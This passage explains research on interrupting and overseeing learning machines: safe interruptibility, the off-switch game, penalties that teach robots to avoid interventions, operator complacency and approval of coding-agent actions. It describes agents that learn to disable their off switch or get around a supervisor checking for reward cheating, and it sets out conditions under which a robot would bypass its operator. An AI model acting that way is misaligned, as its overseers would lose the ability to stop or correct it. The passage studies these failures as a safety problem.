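"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator presses the button, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away, and then returns to its own. The paper calls a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy still comes to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again, so that it doesn't learn to avoid or seek the button.

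### Why Q-learning can ignore a stop and Sarsa cannot

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values, in which Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step the software updates one entry:

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

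The learning rate α determines how far new evidence moves the old estimate. The reward just received is r, the situation that followed is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The two rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, even if the robot did something else. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot carried out next, including any action an operator imposed.

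Suppose that stepping outside earns nothing, carrying a box then earns 1, an imposed stop earns 0, the job ends after either one, and γ is 0.9. Under Q-learning, stepping outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because carrying the box is still the best action available. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes outside. Under Sarsa, the same step is worth 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. The estimate settles at about 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stays inside.

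Sarsa needs only a small change. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, the last term of the update rule uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

Both fixes depend on an accurate log, which must record the shutdown as a different action from carrying a box. If the software recorded it as a failed attempt to carry one, the value of carrying would fall to 0.5, and even Q-learning would give stepping outside a value of only 0.45.

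The proofs assume that the number of situations is finite, that the robot can get from any situation to any other, and that rewards are bounded. They also require the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace, and random exploration to fade slowly enough that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. An operator who always stopped the robot at the same spot would break this last condition, because the robot could never learn what happens if it continues.

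Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail occasionally. In one of their schedules, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. Lowering c to 0.01 would reduce that to under 0.1%, but the robot would explore more slowly, and few people would accept even that failure rate in a button that stops a moving robot arm.

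The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't show how strongly interruptions bias a robot in its first month. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever stop it also doesn't prepare for planned stops. Orseau and Armstrong's example is a nightly shutdown at 2 am, which they say may need a completely different solution. For fleets, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners that operators can interrupt separately, and notes that interruptions may change the joint policy that a central server learns.

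### Which algorithms adapt to an override

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a high-scoring policy can be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied one such method as part of a more general problem, in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. This can happen because an operator overrides the chosen action, a safety limit blocks it, or a damaged motor fails to perform it.

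An algorithm can adapt to overrides by steering towards situations where they are less likely, or by changing what the policy does in the present situation so as not to trigger one. Q-learning does neither, nor does Virtual Sarsa, which, like Safe Sarsa, uses the policy's own next action. Ordinary Sarsa takes account of overrides in later steps but not in the current one, so it learns only the first. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, can learn both.

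Langlois and Everitt tested all four in small simulated grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but its movements then become largely random, making the goal harder to reach.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
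| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm failed one of the two tests. Those that ignored overrides left the off switch alone but also ignored the damage they did to themselves. An agent could pass both tests if developers recorded its drunken stumbling as part of the environment and the supervisor's stops as overrides, but they would have to know in advance which disturbances it should learn from.

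In a third test, the reward was flawed and a supervisor checked for cheating. The algorithms that adapt to overrides learned to get around the supervision. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching them. These two algorithms earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be the best choice because their failures make the faulty reward obvious.

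Some current robot-learning software already has the safer form. The task critic in Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, estimates the value of the next situation from the action the policy would take there, not the one the operator took. But Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa cover finite tables of values, whereas Q-OIL's critics are neural networks, in which changing one estimate also changes others. Langlois and Everitt's experiments used tiny simulated worlds, and neither paper tests its theory on a deployed machine.

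### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes leaving the robot unsure of what people want, so that being stopped gives it useful information.

In their game, a robot that aims to benefit a person is considering an action worth U to that person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

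Suppose U is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected values are:

acting = 20p − 10

waiting = 10p − 10e

| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Acting | Waiting, person never wrong | Waiting, person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
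| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With these values, waiting is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p, so the person must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. This is the same rule as in learning to defer, without the penalty for the interruption. A robot that is 99% confident would bypass a person who is wrong one time in 20.

A robot is sometimes right to bypass its operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot's decision depends on its own confidence, which can be as unreliable as that of the models Pathak and Krishna tested. An overconfident robot would bypass its operator in cases where the operator was right.

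When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

incentive to wait = σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ², the variance of its belief, measures its uncertainty. R measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of the action. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person pressed the switch at random. If the person's decisions don't depend on whether the action is good, R is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

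Later papers also tie a robot's deference to its uncertainty and the person's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

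A robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, so developers can't simply make it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot loses more of its usefulness this way when it has more actions to choose from. Their game covers a single decision in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what people want in other ways, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

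Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that, for almost any goal, a capable system that treats the goal as settled benefits from making an override less likely. He concedes that his argument shows the direction of this incentive but not its size. He calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### What a penalty on interventions teaches

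Many robot developers deliberately give their machines an incentive to avoid interventions by penalising the steps that lead to one. The penalty discourages whatever the robot was doing before the operator intervened, whether or not it was a mistake. For example, if an operator halts an arm because a colleague has walked past, the arm loses reward for a good grip.

The operator's reaction time makes this worse. In the Sirius experiments it was about two seconds, so a penalty on the machine's last movement before the intervention can miss the mistake altogether. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention and makes it weaker further back, where the blame is less certain. It also penalises only the first few interventions in each attempt, so that the total penalty doesn't outweigh the reward for success. The drawback is that later interventions in the same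 attempt carry no penalty of their own.

*GAINS* (2026) gives a robot 10 points for success and subtracts 1 for the step just before an intervention. Its software learns the whole range of scores that may follow an action, because operators step in at different moments in similar situations. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 5% of attempts and triggers one intervention in each. An attempt then scores 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so a robot that stood still would do better as long as nobody intervened. The real-world experiments also subtract 0.05 points for each ordinary step, so standing still for 20 steps loses as many points as one intervention. Operators would also discourage standing still, since the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to step in when progress stalled.

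*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a clear example of the unwanted behaviour. A simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The lander was trained with RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues that penalises only the supervisor's decision to step in. The lander learned to avoid the ground altogether, so it triggered no interventions but never landed.

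Pronovost and colleagues explain this by asking how many policies would avoid every intervention. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids intervention, but if the supervisor objects to only one kind of mistake, a huge number of policies do, and most of them may be useless. Real operators are probably closer to the second case, because they tend to react quickly to danger and let small inefficiencies pass.

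Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. It subtracts 1 for each intervention and a smaller amount for straying from the original policy. The smaller penalty gives the lander an incentive to keep trying to land, and it learned to do so. RIFT also coped with delayed interventions, which made RLIF worse. However, it can only preserve knowledge that the original policy has. When Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy trained only on interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly changed the success rate. All their supervisors were programs, so they did not show whether RIFT works with people.

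A penalty for human help affects a machine's behavior more directly when the machine decides whether to ask for help. In UniIntervene, Lin and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every step at which a person intervenes. Under the same penalty, a robot that requests help would ask only when help would raise its reward by more than the penalty. That is reasonable only if the reward covers everything that can go wrong, including damage.

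Rewarding interventions has the opposite danger. As the example of the jammed bag showed, a bonus for the operator's steps can teach a robot to get stuck, unless a separate critic keeps the bonus from raising the value of earlier steps. Even with a separate critic, the bonus may still reach those earlier steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that their neural networks spread the bonus to similar situations, which they welcome because it guides exploration, and the moments just before a takeover often look much like the moments just after it.

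### Fewer interventions as a company's target

Companies such as Waymo and Physical Intelligence also like to report that their machines need less help. Such figures usually reflect real progress, but the number of interventions depends on people as well as machines:

interventions = problems × share noticed × share acted on

Suppose a fleet of robots has 10 problems per 1,000 hours, and operators notice 80% of them and act on 90% of those. They intervene 7.2 times and leave 2.8 problems uncorrected. The company then reports that interventions have halved to 3.6. This could mean that the robots now have only five problems, of which operators leave 1.4 uncorrected. But interventions would also fall to 3.6 if the robots were no better and operators noticed only 40% of problems, leaving 6.4 uncorrected.

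How often operators intervene also depends on how much effort it takes. *MILE* (2025), which models when people intervene, includes this effort and predicts that someone who can intervene effortlessly may do so continually. A company could therefore see more interventions on the same robots if operators can stop them with a click instead of walking across the warehouse, and would probably see fewer if operators had to justify each stop in writing.

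A target for fewer interventions can also shape the machines even if no training reward depends on interventions. If engineers build several versions of a policy and release the one with the fewest interventions, they do by hand roughly what evolution strategies do. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, that kind of search can favour every available way of avoiding an override. The pressure is much weaker with five versions than with thousands, but it pushes towards the same behaviour, and training each version with Q-learning wouldn't remove that pressure.

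A company can guard against this by counting completed and refused jobs alongside interventions, and by reviewing a random sample of the hours without interventions. Operators could also test the stop button by pressing it at random moments during safe work and recording how quickly each version complies. Engineers could compare how a version works with and without an operator watching, using recordings that play no part in its reward.

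## What reliance on the machine does to the operator

Operators may intervene less because the machine has improved or because they have become less attentive, and the two often happen together. People check a machine less when it has usually been right, and they lose practice at work it now does for them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in 1983, drawing on process plants and aircraft cockpits.

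### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, which are mostly rare and difficult, to the operator. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that people can do this work well only if they have the skill and knowledge that come from controlling the process every day, and automation takes that daily work away.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. The sense of how far and when to move a control fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. They may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. The lost skill matters because people usually take over after something has gone wrong, when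 the work needs more skill than normal.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once acts on very little information. Remote agents who join a robotaxi's trip for a few seconds are in this position repeatedly throughout the day.

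Checking the machine is hard even if nobody has to take over. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pump is slowly failing, the controller may keep opening a valve further, and the temperature will look normal until the valve is fully open.

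Bainbridge also raises a concern about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand and still had those skills, but their successors would not. In Yokkaichi, operators adjusted two valves by hand until a learned controller took over in 2022, and anyone hired since then may never have done it.

Bainbridge bases her argument on examples and earlier studies, not on an experiment of her own. The argument also applies much less to machines that can just stop. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which covers most picking arms but not a power grid or an aircraft in flight.

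### Four effects with different causes

Reliance can cause an operator to fail in several ways that look alike in an accident report.

| Effect | What changes | Typical mistake | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | A person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens | Missing a warning late in a watch | Compare the start and end of a watch |
| Automation complacency | The operator checks a usually reliable machine less and attends to other work | Missing a failure that a glance would have revealed | Remove the other work |
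| Automation bias | The operator accepts the machine's answer in place of their own judgement | Following wrong advice | Compare people given wrong advice with people given none |
| Deskilling | The operator's own ability declines through lack of practice | Taking over and doing the job badly | Switch the machine off |

According to Bainbridge, laboratory studies of watchkeeping show that even highly motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

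Complacency can begin as a sensible decision. An operator with three jobs gives most attention to the two that need it, and the only mistake is checking the third too rarely for how often it fails. Automation bias requires a machine that offers an answer, such as a diagnosis or a suggested route, and can affect even an operator who is alert and watching the screen.

The right remedy depends on which of these problems an operator has. A rest break helps with fading attention but won't restore a lost skill, and an afternoon of manual practice won't make operators check a machine they trust.

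### A flight simulation with an imperfect assistant

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

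For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose software varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. This suggests that the people who missed failures were able to see them but were looking elsewhere.

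*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) gives more detail on an earlier version of the experiment, with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving two or seven for the participant. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the failures left to them, while those whose software had constant reliability still caught few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

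The researchers had told both groups to concentrate on the two manual tasks, so the instructions explain some of the neglect of the gauges but cannot explain the gap between the groups.

More surprisingly, people whose software consistently missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching its failures than people whose software consistently missed two. Within this range, the software's consistency made people less attentive regardless of how reliable it was. The groups were small, however, and even the better software was far less reliable than a machine that a company would put into service.

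### When a better machine lets more failures through

Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 10% of the failures. After retraining it fails only twice in 1,000 hours, but the operator has relaxed and now misses 60%. The number of missed failures is:

missed failures = failures × share missed

The machine now fails 2 times per 1,000 hours instead of 10, but the operator misses 60% of the failures instead of 10%. The number of missed failures therefore rises slightly, from 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 to 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 per 1,000 hours.

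When a machine improves, its operator misses fewer failures in total as long as the share missed grows by a smaller factor than failures fall. Here failures fell fivefold, so the share missed, which started at 10%, had to stay below 50%. Because that share can't exceed 100%, any improvement of more than tenfold would reduce the number missed even if the operator stopped watching altogether.

A failure does some damage even when the operator catches it. In the last three rows of the table, a caught failure counts as 1 unit of damage, and the damage from a missed one varies.

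| Per 1,000 hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Failures caught | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Total damage if a missed failure costs 20 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Total damage if a missed failure costs 41 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Total damage if a missed failure costs 100 | 109.0 | 120.8 |

A warehouse manager would probably welcome this update, since a wrong item in a box leads to a refund and some lost goodwill, but an operator whose missed failures could kill someone should not welcome it.

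The jump from 10% to 60% is invented, and the flight simulation does not support one so steep. In the simulation, operators missed about the same share of malfunctions at both levels of constant reliability, so they missed fewer in total with the better software, which left two malfunctions per block instead of seven. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance after automation that is at least 99% reliable breaks down completely, but they did not test that range. Retraining may also remove the common, recognisable failures first and leave strange ones that even an attentive operator would struggle to spot.

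A missed failure does further harm when the machine learns from its operators. Nobody corrects the failure, so the next version may train on the episode as if it had gone well.

### Patriot crews as monitors

Air defence shows how a whole occupation can turn into monitoring. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory analysis, gun crews once found targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. Long-range bombers and expensive missiles made the work harder, because commanders had to choose which unit should fire at which target. By the 1970s a computer system called Missile Minder could recommend those assignments. Patriot, a missile system the army introduced in the early 1980s, put some of the decision-making into the weapon itself.

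In both Gulf wars, crews used Patriot against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, in which the system conducted the engagement and the operators monitored it. Hawley and colleagues count these engagements as successes. But Patriot units also fired on their own side, particularly in the war that began in 2003. The researchers call the number of such attacks unacceptable and attribute them to errors in classifying the objects the system was tracking.

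A human monitor is supposed to catch machine errors like these. Hawley and colleagues give two general reasons why monitors often don't, skill decay and a loss of situational awareness. Situational awareness is an understanding of what is happening around the system, what those events mean and what is likely to happen next. Operators still need this understanding when a system is automated, but automation can take away the activity through which they used to acquire it.

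The analysis is a guide for commanders and designers, based largely on earlier research. It does not measure how closely the crews were watching or how many of the errors an attentive crew could have caught in time. A crew that believed a wrong label (automation bias) would need different training from one that never looked at the track (complacency).

Hawley and colleagues criticize the army for giving people a new job as supervisors without understanding it. In many such settings, they write, nobody has a good account of what a supervisor does, what support the job needs or how to prepare trainees for it. They don't recommend a return to manual control, because incoming missiles are too fast and modern air battles too complex.

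### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen.

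After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared 795 examinations from about the three months before the software arrived with 648 done with it switched off in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

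Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the records don't include how long each examination took. The reason for referral is also missing for 37% of the patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for a change in the mix of patients.

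The rate for examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the starting level. A different mix of patients or a busier schedule could have lowered both rates. Reliance on the software could also have lowered both, if the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. Chance may have contributed too. The rate at the centre that started highest fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%, and a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one, whatever equipment doctors use.

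Detection of the most dangerous growths did not clearly fall. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas per examination, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a real decline.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they seem unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A change in how doctors look at the screen would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

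A longer study in Japan did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate when working without the software, and the others showed no significant change.

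Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data, doctors found more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI. This is more worrying, because it could mean that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that doctors would hardly have needed AI to see these cancers, which averaged about 2 centimetres across, and that the gap more likely reflects unrecorded differences between the patients.

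That defence is reasonable, but it also weakens their main result. If the two groups differed enough to double the number of cancers, they may also have differed enough to hide a decline in skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and described it as an early signal. A trial designed to test for deskilling would have to measure the same doctors without AI several times, with comparable patients and a steady workload.

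*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. The evidence on reliance therefore does not mean that hospitals should switch the software off. Reliance matters most when the software is unavailable, and when doctors who are used to AI serve as the comparison group in a trial. If those doctors now do worse without AI, the trial will exaggerate its benefit.

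### How programmers supervise coding agents

A coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks by writing files and running commands on the user's computer. The user is its operator and can either approve each action in advance or let the agent work and stop it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people choose between these two approaches as they gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

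New users let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so their less frequent use of manual approval may not mean they had become complacent.

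Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens, while someone who lets the agent work has to watch and step in. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, both approvals and interruptions should have fallen.

This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes. People interrupt for many reasons, including a change of mind. They may also give the agent harder work as they get used to it, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they had wanted from the start. People who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th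 session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that directly tested whether approvals work. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions. The researchers replaced the text of a single request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

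Some testers may have read the command and trusted the agent, which would be automation bias, while others probably clicked without reading. The experiment can't separate the two. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so programmers working on their own projects may well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approvals with an automatic check.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%, so putting a person behind the automatic check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human check adds very little protection when the person approves nearly everything, yet it is often the first fix a company thinks of when software makes mistakes.

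This supports part of Anthropic's reading of its first study. If approvals catch so few dangerous actions, experienced users don't lose much by giving up approvals. It remains unknown whether watching and interrupting catches more, because nobody planted dangerous commands to test this.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a whole task but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most single actions are harmless and people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Still, with a plan the user makes one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones.

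### Testing the remedies

**Scheduled manual work.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A second experiment in the 1992 report tested something similar. People worked by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten, then by hand for another ten. They did no worse after the break from manual control, but ten minutes is far too short to lose a skill, so this doesn't show that manual periods preserve skills.

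The colonoscopy studies are more informative. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If the software caused the fall, doing nearly half the work without it did not prevent it. The Japanese centre had a similar mixture, but its detection rate did not decline. Practice may not be enough, possibly because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge stressed that knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback, and manual work without feedback provides only the use.

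Where manual work is too dangerous or disruptive, she recommended simulators. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast reactions takes a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general problem-solving. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience at work. This could reduce the labour savings that companies buy such systems for.

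A company can plant harmless fake failures and count how many the operator catches. The Anthropic experiment shows that this can reveal a serious weakness that would not appear in ordinary records. There is much less evidence that these tests make operators more attentive.

Suppose a machine fails twice in 1,000 hours and the company plants one test failure every 20 hours. The operator encounters 52 failures instead of two and has a reason to keep looking. If they catch 20 of the 50 tests, their true detection rate is probably between 26% and 54%. This estimate is rough, but it is much better than waiting years for enough real failures. A larger share of the alarms would also call for a response, which would ease the problem of false alarms described earlier.

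Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling operators that some failures are tests should reduce this risk, but they may then mistake a real emergency for a test. Developers also have to keep the planted failures out of the training data, or the next version will learn from them as if they were real.

In the flight simulation, varying the software's reliability clearly improved detection, but doing this deliberately in a working system usually wouldn't be worthwhile. The retrained machine fails twice in 1,000 hours, and its operator misses 1.2 of those failures. If the company ran the old version half of the time, failures would average six per 1,000 hours. The operator would have to catch 80% of them to miss only 1.2, and the company would still have to deal with the failures the operator caught. The finding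 is more useful as a warning that operators most need other reasons to check when the machine's performance has stayed the same for a long time.

A doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. This should counter automation bias, since the doctor has no answer to copy, and it keeps the doctor in practice. It would also give developers a human judgement free of the machine's influence, which they could use in retraining. Budzyń and colleagues mention such "cognitive forcing" techniques, but only as a topic for future studies.

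Bainbridge cites an older study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Asking operators for their own judgement first deliberately creates this double work. It may be worthwhile for a biopsy, where an extra minute matters little, but not for a car approaching an obstacle.

The strongest laboratory evidence supports giving operators less to do. In the 1993 experiment, complacency disappeared when people had no other tasks. The Anthropic testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already received, which suggests asking operators to approve fewer, more important actions. The same reasoning supports limiting how many robots one person supervises.

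However, taking away every other task would make attention fade again. The participants who monitored so well worked in half-hour sessions, and in the 1992 version the software left them a malfunction to deal with at least every five minutes on average. An operator whose only job was to watch a machine that fails twice in 1,000 hours would work full time for about three months, on average, between failures. Such an operator needs alarms, short watches and some other work that they can drop at once.

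## Testing and releasing a retrained system to operators who know the old one

Even an attentive operator can't check everything, so operators learn where a machine tends to fail and look there first. A crew chief who knows that an arm drops shiny bags may watch those picks closely and ignore the rest. Retraining might fix the problem with shiny bags but introduce one with thin envelopes, which the crew chief stopped checking long ago. More wrong items can then reach customers even though the new version is more accurate overall.

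### How a more accurate version can let more errors through

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. They argue that such a partnership works only if the person understands when the system fails, and that an update can contradict what the person has learned from experience. They call the property that protects this knowledge compatibility:

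compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 900. The new version fails 60 cases that the old one handled, so it keeps 740 of the 800 correct results, a compatibility of 92.5%. It also fixes 160 of the old version's 200 failures and leaves 40. Of its 100 errors, 40 are in cases where the operator knows the system fails, and 60 are in cases where the operator has learned to trust it.

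The table compares two operators. Both catch only 10% of the failures in places where they trust the system, but one catches 90% of the familiar failures and the other catches 50%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 200 | 100 |
| Errors missed by the operator who catches 90% of familiar failures | 20 | 58 |
| Errors missed by the operator who catches 50% of familiar failures | 100 | 74 |

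The machine's errors have halved, but the better operator now misses nearly three times as many as before, while the weaker operator misses fewer. With these numbers, the update lets more errors through only if the operator was catching more than about 66% of the old version's failures. Updates are therefore riskiest for the operators who know the machine best.

The loss shrinks as operators learn the new version's faults, but they can learn only from errors they find out about. A crew chief who hears of every wrong envelope may adjust within a day. If the only sign of an error is a customer's complaint three weeks later, the next update may arrive before the complaint does.

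### Penalising new errors during training

On data from three high-stakes fields, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training treats all errors alike and takes no account of what the old version got right. Their remedy is an extra penalty for new errors. In simplified form, training minimises:

total penalty = all errors + λ × errors on cases the old version got right

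The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Raising it makes training favor keeping what worked in the old version, even if the new version fixes fewer of the old failures.

Suppose the developer can choose between the version above and a more cautious one, which gets 880 cases right and introduces only 10 new errors. The penalties are 100 + 60λ for the first and 120 + 10λ for the second, so training selects the cautious version when λ is above 0.4. Its compatibility is 98.75%. The better operator would miss 20 of its errors, as many as with the old version, but would have far fewer failures to correct.

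The more accurate version is sometimes the better choice, though. Once the operator knows either version well enough to catch 90% of its failures, 10 errors per 1,000 cases get through with the more accurate version and 12 with the cautious one. If learning takes 1,000 cases, the more accurate version lets 38 more errors through in that time and then needs another 19,000 cases to make up for them. The cautious version is therefore better for a company that updates its machines more often than every 20,000 cases, but the more accurate one is better if nobody checks the machine's work.

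Compatibility also counts every new error equally. Sixty new errors scattered at random are harder for operators to learn than sixty that all involve thin envelopes, and running a red light is a worse mistake for a car than parking too far from the curb. Developers could penalize dangerous new errors more heavily, but they would have to know which ones to look for.

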